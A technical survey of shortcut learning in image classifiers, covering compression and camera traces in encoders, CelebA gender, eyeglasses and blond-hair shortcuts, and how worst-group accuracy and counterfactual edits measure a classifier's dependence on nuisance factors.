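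Ramos and colleagues give an example in the conference version, using one test picture and a vision-language ConvNeXt encoder. When all pictures had the same compression, four of the test picture's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the correct class. The number rose to eight when only the correct class shared the test picture's compression setting, and fell to two when only the wrong classes did. The picture was chosen as an illustration, but the average accuracies moved in the same directions. Compression had the largest effect of the four kinds of processing. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, while the self-supervised encoders were hardly affected.

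Both arrangements are extreme, because the researchers built a separate training set for each test picture. When they gave all the training pictures one setting and the test picture another, or assigned settings at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. A change in compression did little harm unless compression was correlated with the label, as it was in the eyeglasses experiment.

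Cameras had a similar effect. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone (usually a recent one) and once with an older digital camera, and used one photograph from each pair to search for the other. The two photographs were nearly identical in content, so the search should have been easy. One encoder found the match almost every time, but its success rate fell below 85% when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the search photograph.

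Ramos and colleagues suspected that the families differ because self-supervised training usually includes strong random changes to colour and sharpness, while CLIP's training does not. When they trained a CLIP-style encoder with and without such changes, the changes greatly reduced the information it retained about processing, and reduced camera information less consistently. These changes can't be the only factor, since SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, retains less about JPEG settings than its relatives although its training doesn't use them heavily.

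### Links between content and compression in the training data

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traced encoders' sensitivity to compression and camera settings back to their training data. If photographs of some subjects tend to have particular settings, those settings help predict the subject, so training can lead the encoder to retain information about them.

The link between JPEG settings and object categories can be measured with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. It was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet collection of 1,000 categories and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on the larger collection were consistently more sensitive to compression and camera data. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the collections also differ in size and number of categories, and the training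 procedures differed slightly.

A controlled experiment gives much stronger support. The researchers assigned each of the 1,000 categories one of 22 JPEG settings, with qualities from 75 to 95. They re-saved each picture at its category's setting with a chosen probability, and otherwise at a random one. Then they trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data. As the probability rose, three things happened:

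- The network's output contained more information about JPEG settings, and also about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the categories.
- Recognition of the original test pictures got worse once the link was strong.
- Recognition improved on test pictures that the researchers had re-saved by the same rule as the training pictures.

This repeats the eyeglasses result in a larger network with much subtler compression. The shortcut was also less complete than in the eyeglasses experiment, where compression alone was always enough to determine the answer. Here, 1,000 categories shared 22 compression settings, or about 45 categories per setting, so compression could only narrow down the answer.

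When the JPEG setting had no link to the image category, predicting the setting from the network's output was only about as accurate as guessing, and less accurate than after training on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that the natural correlations matter. Random re-saving may also have made the network less sensitive to different settings within each category, which would explain part of the difference.

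For camera data, the researchers used about 40 million captioned web pictures that still had Exif tags, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and eyewear pictures had a different distribution of lens apertures from wedding pictures. The researchers then trained CLIP-style networks on three sets of 6.4 million pictures, in which the link between topic and camera data, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The strongest link consistently made camera type interfere more with the search for matching photographs, and the weakest tended to reduce the interference. The effect on how well a classifier could recover the camera data was less clear.

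### Reducing the sensitivity

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring during training. The second added a linear layer after a trained encoder, whose weights stayed frozen. They trained a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. Then they adjusted the layer to make the classifier's predictions as uninformative as possible, while keeping the layer's output close to the encoder's original output and pushing apart pictures that shared a setting. They repeated these two steps ten times.

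To measure interference, they took the difference in accuracy between the two extreme arrangements:

$$\Delta = \left|A_{\text{correct class shares the setting}} - A_{\text{wrong classes share the setting}}\right|$$

For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the results were:

| Remedy | JPEG setting recovered | Interference from JPEG | Interference from resizing | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
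| None | 37.3% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points | 78.2% |
| Changes during training | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 76.5% |

Together, the two remedies almost eliminated interference from compression, although a classifier could still identify the compression setting more often than chance. The added layer also reduced interference from resizing, although the researchers trained it only on JPEG settings. Ordinary accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. Adding the layer to widely used encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly.

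With no remedy, interference from JPEG settings was only 2.7 points even in the worst arrangement. The natural link between JPEG settings and labels in ImageNet is weak, and this network learned to discard most of the trace. Information about JPEG settings peaked in its middle layers and then declined, whereas in a network trained with a strong artificial link it kept increasing towards the output.

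Images can carry these traces even when they are all saved at the same quality. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image generator, all saved at the same high quality, and measured interference of 2.0 points from JPEG settings and 6.1 from resizing. They suggest that the generator had reproduced compression and camera traces from its training photographs.

### An eyeglasses detector built on such an encoder

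Neither encoder study tested face attributes or used CelebA. The closest match is the eyewear topic, but it groups web pictures by caption, and many may be product photographs with no face. Any conclusion about an eyeglasses detector is therefore an inference from other tasks.

Suppose a developer trains a linear classifier to detect glasses from the output of a frozen CLIP encoder. A linear classifier can recover mild JPEG settings from such output, so this one could use them to predict glasses. If the training pictures with glasses came from a more heavily compressed source, using the compression would lower the average loss, and the classifier would probably give it some weight. It would then tend to miss glasses in less compressed photographs and to report them in more compressed photographs of faces without glasses.

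The error would probably be well below 65%, because glasses frames are much clearer at 224 pixels or more than they were in the small network's input. If compression were also unrelated to glasses in the developer's pictures, the classifier would be unlikely to learn to rely on it. Different compression in later photographs should then do little harm, as it did in the unlinked arrangements that Ramos and colleagues tested.

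Choosing a self-supervised encoder would lower the risk. Adding the layer might too, and the developer could train it on re-saved ImageNet pictures without any face labels. But thin wire frames are also fine detail, so a layer that suppresses low-level compression traces could weaken the evidence for glasses as well. Accuracy on ImageNet's objects might not reveal this loss.

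## Gender, hair, clothing and background as cues

Brightness and compression affect the whole picture, but a shortcut can also be something in it. In another experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a network to tell men from women, with glasses as the nuisance factor.

### Glasses as a shortcut for gender

This time the experimenters created the correlation by choosing which CelebA pictures to use, without editing any. In the training set and the matching test set, most of the men wear glasses and most of the women don't. In the flipped set, all the women wear glasses and none of the men do. Each set is half men and half women. The training set has 16,982 pictures, the matching test set has 4,224 and the flipped set has 1,120.

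The flipped set is small because CelebA has few pictures of women with glasses. The validation and test splits seem to contain 2,672 pictures with glasses, which equals the 2,112 men in the matching set plus the 560 women in the flipped set, so the experimenters probably used every such picture.

After standard training, a small convolutional network misclassified 2.0% of the matching set and 38.5% of the flipped set. A network that relied only on glasses would have misclassified nearly all of the flipped set, so the rest of the face usually outweighed them. In the compression experiment, the nuisance factor determined the answer far more often, in 65% of the flipped pictures. One likely reason is that glasses are hard to see in very small pictures, whereas hair, makeup, beards and face shape all help distinguish men from women.

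Visible objects aren't always weaker shortcuts than image quality. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, tested several alterations, applying each to training pictures of the handwritten digit 8 and then to all the test digits. A small mark in one corner lowered accuracy more than blur or a colour shift did.

Choosing pictures instead of editing them rules out image damage as an explanation for the errors, but it also makes the cause less certain. Men who wear glasses may be older than other men, or be outdoors more often if the glasses are sunglasses, and the network could have used those differences too.

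Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen repeated the experiment with six training sets of the same size. The sets differed in the share of men among 500 grouped photographs, which show the same people more than once. Standard training ignores the grouping, yet its error on the flipped set rose with the share of men:

| Men among the grouped photographs | Error, matching set | Error, flipped set |
|---|---|---|
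| 50% | 2.0% | 38.5% |
| 75% | 2.0% | 43.4% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 47.6% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 49.0% |
| 99% | 1.7% | 50.1% |
| 100% | 1.9% | 49.4% |

The experimenters don't explain the rise. Perhaps the grouped photographs supplied most of the exceptions to the rule, such as a woman pictured both with and without her glasses. With only men in the groups, the network would then have seen almost no women with glasses. An error near 50% would fit a network that classifies every woman with glasses as a man and gets the men right, but the published rates don't separate women from men. If this explanation is correct, a couple of hundred exceptions among 17,000 pictures made a difference of about 11 percentage points, which was not visible in the results on the matching set.

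The experimenters also tried better features. They ran the pictures through Inception V3, a large network already trained on ImageNet, and fitted a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to its output. The error was 5.5% on the matching set and 30.3% on the flipped set. The gap between the two sets shrank from 36.5 to 24.8 points but remained large. The features may not account for all of the improvement, because the classifier changed as well. The small network fitted its training pictures perfectly, while the logistic regression got 5.7% of them wrong.

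### Blond hair and gender

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set up what has become the most used test of shortcut learning on CelebA. The classifier has to say whether a person's hair is blond, and the nuisance factor is gender. Unlike the brightness correlation, this one was in the data from the start. Chakraborty and colleagues list the size of each group in the training split:

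| Group | Training photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

The correlation is lopsided. Men make up nearly half of the non-blond pictures but only 6% of the blond ones. Gender is also useless as a cue by itself, because most women in CelebA aren't blond either, and the best guess for both sexes is "not blond". It becomes useful in combination with the hair. If the hair gives equally strong evidence for men and women, the correct odds for the training data are

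$$\text{odds of blond} = \text{evidence from the hair} \times \frac{\text{blond pictures of that gender}}{\text{non-blond pictures of that gender}}$$

Suppose the hair in a picture favours "blond" by twenty to one. If the prior odds of "blond" are 0.32 for women and 0.021 for men, the probability of "blond" is about 86% for a woman and 29% for a man. A classifier using these probabilities would label the woman blond and the man not blond on the same evidence, and standard training would reward it for doing so.

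Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet pictures. They compared three versions of standard training:

| Version | Blond men, training | Blond men, test | All test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to the end | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Stopped early | 14.2% | 25.0% | 94.6% |

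With the usual settings, the network correctly classified practically every blond man in its training set but fewer than half of the new ones, because it had memorised the exceptions it was trained on. The other two versions limit memorisation, but with them the network misclassified many of the blond men in the training set rather than learning what blond hair looks like on a man. Blond men are less than 1% of the training pictures, so errors on them add little to the average loss.

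The test split contains only 180 pictures of blond men, so an accuracy of 41.1% means 74 correct answers. The 106 mistakes are only about half a percent of the test split. With so few pictures, chance could move the 41.1% by about seven points either way.

The 41% result for standard training on CelebA also depends on the training settings. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports a search over learning rates and weight penalties. Two combinations brought standard training above 60% on the worst group, but most left it at 60% or below.

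Delzer and Bender made the task harder by using only 800 training pictures. In one version, half of the non-blond pictures showed men, but only eight of the 400 blond ones did. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 40.6% accuracy on its worst group. In a second version, with two groups of eight, it reached 38.2%. The similarity to Sagawa and colleagues' figure is partly a coincidence, because the network was smaller and half of the training pictures were blond. The same kind of network had a worst-group accuracy below 10% when the nuisance factor was a watermark in a task about smiling. Delzer and Bender had expected gender to be the less damaging cue, because a network has to infer it from several simpler features, such as beards, hairstyles, chins, eyebrows and makeup. However, the two tasks have different labels, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to the cue alone.

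Could the pictures of blond men simply be hard, or their labels wrong? A test of Qwen2-VL, a general model that takes both images and text, suggests otherwise. *SpurLens* (2025) describes asking it whether the person in each picture had blond hair, and comparing the answers with CelebA's labels:

| Label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 96.6% correct | 98.3% correct |
| Non-blond | 81.7% correct | 74.8% correct |

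Most of the hair that CelebA labels blond is evidently recognisable as blond on men too. But Qwen2-VL also classified 18% of the non-blond men and 25% of the non-blond women as blond, and a classifier with such a low threshold will miss few blond people of either sex. The researchers don't consider the gaps between men and women very meaningful, because the labels are noisy and hair colour is often ambiguous even to people. The larger gap, among non-blond people, could come from a gender shortcut or from more women having hair close to blond.

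Low accuracy on blond men doesn't show which of their features the classifier used. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) looks for more direct evidence with counterfactual images, which are pictures altered to change one classifier's answer. When the blond-hair score rose, a separate gender classifier's score for "male" fell slightly, with a relative change of −0.052. This fits a blond-hair classifier that uses gender. It also fits a gender classifier that uses hair colour, since lightening the hair would then lower the "male" score.

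### What the gender label leaves out

CelebA's 40 attributes don't include hair length, so Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, judged by eye from the pictures that short hair is more often non-blond. Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, likewise describe most of the dataset's blond people as women with long hair. The two papers share an author, and neither gives a count.

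Noohdani and colleagues could use the labels for other properties of hair. Across the whole dataset, 46% of blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others. Only 166 of 29,983 blond people (0.6%) are bald or wear a hat, compared with 8% of the others. This second difference is unsurprising because labellers can't see the colour of hair that is missing or covered.

These figures don't show that waviness predicts blond hair once gender is known. If about 49% of women and 9% of men had wavy hair, regardless of its colour, the different shares of women among blond and non-blond people would alone produce both percentages. Testing for a separate link would require comparing blond women with non-blond women, and blond men with non-blond men.

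The network receives pixels, not gender labels, and long, wavy hair may be easier to detect than a person's gender. What researchers describe as a gender shortcut could therefore be partly a hair-length shortcut. Compared with a classifier that relies on gender, one that relies on hair length would miss more blond women with short hair and fewer blond men with long hair. Worst-group accuracy can't separate these explanations, because the four standard groups put short-haired and long-haired blond women together. Separating them would require hair-length labels.

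### Shirt collars and backgrounds

Linhardt and colleagues found a case in which clothing seems to have served as a cue. They trained a convolutional network to detect blond hair, reaching 93% test accuracy, and then imagined a user who receives the network without its training data. The user has a few hundred pictures that the network classified correctly, and heatmaps that mark the hair as the reason. Even so, the network may have learned shortcuts that these pictures don't trigger.

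Their remedy weakens whatever the approved pictures leave unused. At several layers, it breaks the network's activity into separate patterns and multiplies the strength $h_k$ of each pattern by

$$c_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]+\lambda}$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the approved pictures and $\lambda$ controls how severe the pruning is. A pattern whose average squared strength is nine times $\lambda$ keeps 90% of its strength. One at a ninth of $\lambda$ keeps only 10%.

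The researchers then compared heatmaps for new pictures before and after pruning. Shirt and suit collars counted heavily against "blond" in the original network but much less after pruning. The researchers hadn't been looking for collars and noticed them only in the pictures whose scores had changed strongly.

They also measured recall, the share of people labelled blond that the network identifies as blond, for test pictures with each CelebA attribute. After pruning, recall rose substantially for people with neckties, people with goatees and men in general, but hardly changed over the whole dataset. It fell for people in hats and in blurry pictures, where the hair is hidden or hard to see. Apparently the network had been using weaker cues in those pictures, and pruning removed them.

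The heatmaps make a collar shortcut plausible, but nobody removed the collars from these pictures to see whether the predictions changed. The recall figures don't confirm the shortcut either. Neckties and goatees are both associated with men, so a network that relied less on masculine facial features would show the same improvement. A better test would be to edit an open neckline onto a man in a suit while leaving his face and hair unchanged.

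The evidence on backgrounds in CelebA is weaker still. The darker backgrounds behind glasses wearers were only a hypothetical example. The best-known background experiment, also by Sagawa and colleagues, used birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. A model trained in the standard way had an accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

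A similar experiment is possible with CelebA faces and would show whether an eyeglasses or blond-hair classifier depends on the background. Without such edits, researchers would need background labels, which CelebA lacks. This may be why gender, which is labeled, dominates the research.

### When a cue is part of the label

With blond hair, it is easy to say what the nuisance factor is. A man with blond hair is blond, so gender can't be part of what the label means. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, give a formal definition that suits this kind of case. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the nuisance factor. The training data follow a distribution $P$, and the test data follow another distribution $Q$ with

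$$Q(Y) = P(Y), \qquad Q(X \mid Y, Z) = P(X \mid Y, Z)$$

In the hair example, the training and test data have the same share of blond people, and blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women each look the same in both. Only the proportion of men and women within each hair colour changes. Yi and colleagues prove that a classifier has the same average loss under every such change if its output is statistically independent of $Z$ among people with the same label. A blond-hair classifier meets this condition if its scores for blond men and blond women have the same distribution, and likewise for non-blond men and women.

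The second equation is a strong assumption. If blond men in a new collection had longer hair than those in CelebA, blond men would not look the same in the two sets. The guarantee for gender would then give no information about the classifier's performance.

The definition also leaves the choice of $Z$ to the researcher. Yi and colleagues require only that $Z$ not be a cause of the label, which is hard to decide for some of CelebA's labels, such as "Attractive" when $Z$ is makeup. The labellers judged photographs, and makeup may have affected their judgment. If the label means that a labeller found the person attractive, makeup can be one of its causes, and a classifier can legitimately use it. But makeup is a nuisance factor if the label is supposed to describe the face apart from grooming. The labelling instructions might have settled the question, but they are unpublished.

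If the labellers held men and women to different standards for "Attractive", a classifier that copied those standards perfectly would still have high accuracy in every group, because worst-group accuracy treats the labels as correct. This metric can show that a classifier departs from the labels more often for men than for women, but not whether the labels themselves are biased.

Whether a classifier should use hair colour to predict "Young" depends on whether the label refers to a person's age or to how old they look. Dyeing grey hair makes someone look younger without changing their age, so hair colour is part of what the classifier should judge if the label means looking young. If the label means age, grey hair is only indirect evidence, but the classifier should still use it in most settings because hair tends to turn grey as people get older.

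A correlation can be useful even when the cue doesn't cause the label. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the amount of light at night. The phase of the moon affects both, so changing the tide wouldn't make the night brighter, but the relationship is stable and can support predictions. Hair length is a less dependable sign of age than greyness because fashions differ between places and decades.

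If applied strictly, the causal test would rule out most of the visible evidence for gender. A man who shaves, grows his hair or puts on makeup is still a man, so beards, hair length and makeup would all be nuisance factors, leaving a classifier little to use beyond the shape of the face. It makes more sense to ask how each cue's relationship to gender is likely to change where the classifier will be used. A full beard is a more reliable cue than hair length, because women with full beards are rare while women with short hair are common almost everywhere.

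Whether a cue is a nuisance factor also depends on the classifier's purpose. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen describe a 2017 study by Kuehlkamp and colleagues of systems that predicted gender from pictures of the iris. Earlier work had reported high accuracy, but accuracy dropped on pictures of people without cosmetics. Mascara makes eyelashes thicker and darker, and the software that isolated the iris hadn't completely removed the lashes. Makeup was a nuisance factor in that study because the researchers wanted to know whether iris texture differs between men and women. Someone sorting an archive of similar portraits by gender could reasonably let a classifier use makeup, provided they checked its mistakes on women who wear none.

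## How dependence on a nuisance factor is measured

The most direct way to measure how much a classifier depends on a nuisance factor is to compare its errors on test sets that differ only in that factor.

### Four test sets and one invented detector

A small invented model of an eyeglasses detector lets us calculate what each kind of test set reveals. Half the pictures show glasses, and every picture has two scores. The core score $C$ is the evidence from frames and lenses, and the brightness score $B$ is how light the picture is. Among pictures with the same label, the two scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The core score averages +1.5 for pictures with glasses and −1.5 for pictures without. In the training data, the brightness score averages +1 with glasses and −1 without.

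The detector computes

$$s = 1.5\,C + B$$

and answers "glasses" if $s$ is above zero. Standard training would arrive at these weights, because the best weight for each score here is proportional to its average.

Let $m$ be the average brightness score of the test pictures with glasses, and $-m$ that of the pictures without. For a person with glasses, $s$ then averages $1.5 \times 1.5 + m$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1^2} = 1.80$. The detector misses the glasses whenever $s$ falls below zero, so

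$$\text{error} = \Phi\left(-\frac{2.25 + m}{1.80}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. People without glasses have the same error rate by symmetry.

On a matching test set, $m$ is 1 and the error is $\Phi(-1.80)$, or 3.6%. On a neutral set, where brightness is uninformative, $m$ is 0 and the error is $\Phi(-1.25)$, or 10.6%. On a flipped set, $m$ is −1 and the error is $\Phi(-0.69)$, or 24.4%. A detector that used the core score alone would have an error of $\Phi(-1.5)$, or 6.7%, on all three sets.

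The same calculation works for other weights on brightness:

| Weight on brightness | Matching | Neutral | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 10.6% | 24.4% |
| 1.5 | 3.9% | 14.4% | 36.2% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 18.4% | 46.0% |

The matching set is almost useless for measuring dependence. Detectors with weights of 0.5 and 2 have nearly the same error on it, although the first is wrong on 13% of the flipped set and the second on 46%. The errors in the row for 1.5 are close to the 4% and 37% that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found with their real detector, but other assumptions about the two scores could produce the same numbers.

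The flipped set is the most sensitive of the three, but few real changes would reverse a correlation exactly, so its results are not a forecast. A neutral set better predicts errors where lighting is unrelated to glasses, but it can miss a mild dependence. With a weight of 0.5, for example, the neutral error is only one percentage point higher than for a detector that ignores brightness.

A detector's error rate can also differ between neutral sets. Mixing equal numbers of matching and flipped pictures makes brightness uninformative too, but the detector with a weight of 1 gets 14.0% of that mixture wrong, compared with 10.6% of the previous neutral set. The mixture contains more very bright and very dark pictures. Error rates from two neutral sets are therefore comparable only if brightness varies about as much in both.

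Adding 2 to every brightness score in the original neutral set, as a sunnier location might, raises the average $s$ to 4.25 for people with glasses and −0.25 for people without. The detector then misses about 1% of the people with glasses and wrongly reports glasses on 44% of those without. (Adding 1 instead gives error rates of 3.6% and 24.4%, because the pictures with glasses then resemble the matching set and the bare faces resemble the flipped set.) This test shows which way brightness shifts the detector's answers if the researchers report the two classes separately.

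An overall error rate can hide a detector's dependence on brightness. Suppose only 6.5% of the pictures show glasses, as in CelebA. Brightening every picture by 2 gives an overall error of 42%. Darkening every picture by 2 gives an overall error below 4%, even though the detector then misses 44% of the glasses.

### Worst-group accuracy and its noise

Worst-group accuracy measures how well a classifier does on the flipped pictures within an ordinary test set. In the mixture of matching and flipped pictures, the two worst groups are dark pictures with glasses and bright pictures without them. The detector's accuracy on each is 75.6%, the same as on the flipped set. This method works only if the test set has enough flipped pictures, and correlated data tend to have few of them.

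CelebA's test split has only 180 blond men. If a classifier is right about a share $p$ of $n$ pictures, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{180}} \approx 0.027$$

for an accuracy of 85%. A reported 85% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 90%. An overall accuracy of 95% on the whole split has a standard error of only 0.15 points. Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove the uncertainty about blond men, because every run faces the same 180 photographs.

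Two methods are easier to compare when they are tested on the same photographs, because only the photographs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 20 of the 180, and the first method is right on 12 of those and the second on 8. The first method leads by 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5. Many published differences between methods on CelebA are no larger than that, and they need this kind of comparison before they can be treated as strong evidence that one method is better.

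Some variants of the task have even smaller groups. *HSFM* (2026) uses a more strongly correlated version of CelebA with 100 test photographs in each group, which raises the standard error at 85% accuracy to 3.6 points. Chance also affects which settings are chosen for a method. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method. CelebA's validation split contains 182 blond men. If 16 equally good classifiers made independent mistakes on them, the one with the highest score would appear almost five points more accurate than it was. Real classifiers share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but part of a setting's apparent advantage may be chance.

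The lowest of several noisy accuracy measurements also tends to fall below the true lowest accuracy. If a classifier's true accuracy were 85% on each of four groups of 100 pictures, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 81%, and with 64 such groups it would average about 76%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which builds datasets with varying numbers of classes and visual styles, derives this drop for the general case and suggests averaging over the few worst groups instead. With eight classes and eight styles, choosing models by the average of their three worst groups almost always gave fairer results.

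The worst group can also change from one evaluation to the next. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) studies classifiers that output a set of possible labels, and measures how often the set contains the right one. When each group had its own threshold, the group that most often came last was last in only 30% to 41% of evaluations. Chance alone would give 25% with four groups.

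Label errors distort results more in a rare group. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* found blond people labelled "non-blond" in CelebA. The opposite error, labelling non-blond men as blond, would distort the accuracy for blond men more. Chakraborty and colleagues count 7,535 non-blond men in the test split. If labellers had mistaken 0.2% of non-blond men for blond, about 15 of the 180 men labelled blond would not be blond, and a perfect classifier would score 92% on that group.

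Even an exact worst-group accuracy applies only to the kinds of picture in that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the mix of bird species within the smallest group of the Waterbirds test, which pairs birds with land or water backgrounds. One training method had done very well on the original test pictures, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 35% on the new mix. A change in hair length among blond men could have a similar effect in CelebA.

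A classifier with high worst-group accuracy can still produce many false positives. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, where precision is the share of positive answers that are correct. This can happen when group sizes are very unequal, as in CelebA. A classifier that classifies 90% of every group correctly would find 162 of the 180 blond men but also call about 750 non-blond men blond, so only 18% of the men it called blond would actually be blond.

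### Accuracy by brightness bin

Brightness varies continuously, so researchers can also sort the test pictures from dark to bright, group them into bins, and compute the accuracy in each bin. The accuracy gap is the highest bin accuracy minus the lowest.

Researchers first have to decide how to measure brightness. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, uses L*, a lightness scale designed to follow human perception. It keeps pictures with values from 51 to 77, the middle three fifths of its collection. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), a study of face recognition, measures the grey level of the face alone, excluding the background. But a dark face region can mean dim light or dark skin, so a bin of such pictures would mix the two.

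For the invented detector on the original neutral set, the errors at five brightness scores are:

| Brightness score | Glasses missed | Glasses wrongly reported | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 43.4% | 0.2% | 21.8% |
| −1 | 20.2% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 20.2% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 43.4% | 21.8% |

The gap between the middle and either end is 15 points, but a gap like this can arise without a shortcut. Suppose a second detector uses the core score alone, and darkness makes faces harder to see, shrinking the average core scores from ±1.5 to ±0.75. Its error in the dark bin is 22.7%, almost the same as the first detector's 21.8%. The difference between the detectors appears only when errors are counted separately for each label. The second detector makes as many mistakes on faces with glasses as on faces without them, while nearly all of the first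 detector's mistakes are missed glasses.

Real frames complicate this test. If darkness hides them completely, the picture looks like a bare face, so even a detector that ignores brightness will miss glasses without wrongly reporting any. A rise in false reports of glasses on bare faces as brightness increases is better evidence of a shortcut, because poor visibility doesn't readily explain those errors in well-lit images.

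The accuracy gap is noisy for the same reason as worst-group accuracy. Splitting Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's balanced eyeglasses test set of 2,578 pictures into ten bins would leave about 258 pictures in each. If the true accuracy were 90% in every bin, chance alone would produce an average gap of almost six percentage points.

A similar comparison, with makeup in place of brightness, shows why the two kinds of error need separate reporting. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CelebA to detect smiles. Its accuracy was 90.2% for people labelled as wearing heavy makeup and 88.7% for everyone else, a gap of 1.5 points. But it wrongly classified 19.0% of unsmiling people with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of the others, and it missed 4.1% of smiles with heavy makeup, compared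 with 9.8% without. Makeup, or something that accompanies it, seems to push the network towards answering "smiling". However, the two groups contain different people, whose smiles may also differ.

### Changing one picture at a time

Running the classifier on a photograph and an edited copy avoids this problem, because the edit is meant to leave the person, pose and expression unchanged. In the invented model, adding 2 to the brightness of every neutral picture changes 22% of the answers, all from "no glasses" to "glasses".

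Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" on this basis. They start with images that lack the suspected cue and that the classifier doesn't assign to the cue's class. They then add the cue and measure the share of images that the classifier now assigns to that class. They call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 and "normal" if it scores below 0.1. The invented detector scores 0.44 when the edit adds 2 to the brightness, and it would score higher after a stronger edit. For a property that varies by degree, the score means little unless it is reported with the size of the edit.

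Brightness is easy to edit directly, but makeup or age is not. Denton and colleagues used a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of 128 numbers $z$ into an artificial face. For each attribute they estimated the lists that would produce 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction $d$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary then served as a control for the attribute. Moving $z$ a little along the "Young" direction, for example, makes the face look slightly younger. With $f$ as the smiling classifier's score between 0 and 1, they defined its score sensitivity as

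$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

averaged over many random faces. A second measure, classification sensitivity, replaces the score with the yes/no answer, and they also counted changes to "smiling" and to "not smiling" separately.

Denton and colleagues balanced the photographs for smiling before estimating a direction for each attribute, so that moving a face along the makeup direction, for example, wouldn't also add a smile. The smiling classifier's score still changed when faces were moved along the directions for several attributes that should have nothing to do with smiling. The change was roughly proportional to the distance moved, and larger for faces that were initially close to the decision threshold. In examples they inspected, the classification changed although the mouth looked nearly the same.

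The makeup direction still often altered the hairstyle or hair colour as well, and moving along one direction could also add or remove a beard. The generator had learned these correlations between attributes from CelebA. A change in the smiling score after such an edit may therefore be due to the change in hair. Denton and colleagues proposed asking people which other attributes seem to change in each pair of pictures, but left that study for later.

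In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Saloni Dash and colleagues try to control the edits more tightly by giving the generator the attributes separately from the rest of the picture. An encoder converts a real photograph into numbers. The researchers then change an attribute, update any others that it affects under their assumed causal model, and generate a new picture. They compare this with a picture generated from the original attributes rather than with the photograph, because the generator's flaws would otherwise count as part of the edit.

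Their bias measure for a classifier of the "Attractive" label is

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{no} \to \text{yes}) - P(\text{yes} \to \text{no})$$

where each term is the share of all pictures whose answer changes in that direction. They took 10,000 test photographs and left out those that already had the attribute:

| Edit | Answers changed | Of these, changed to "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
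| Left-right flip | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Plain brightening | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
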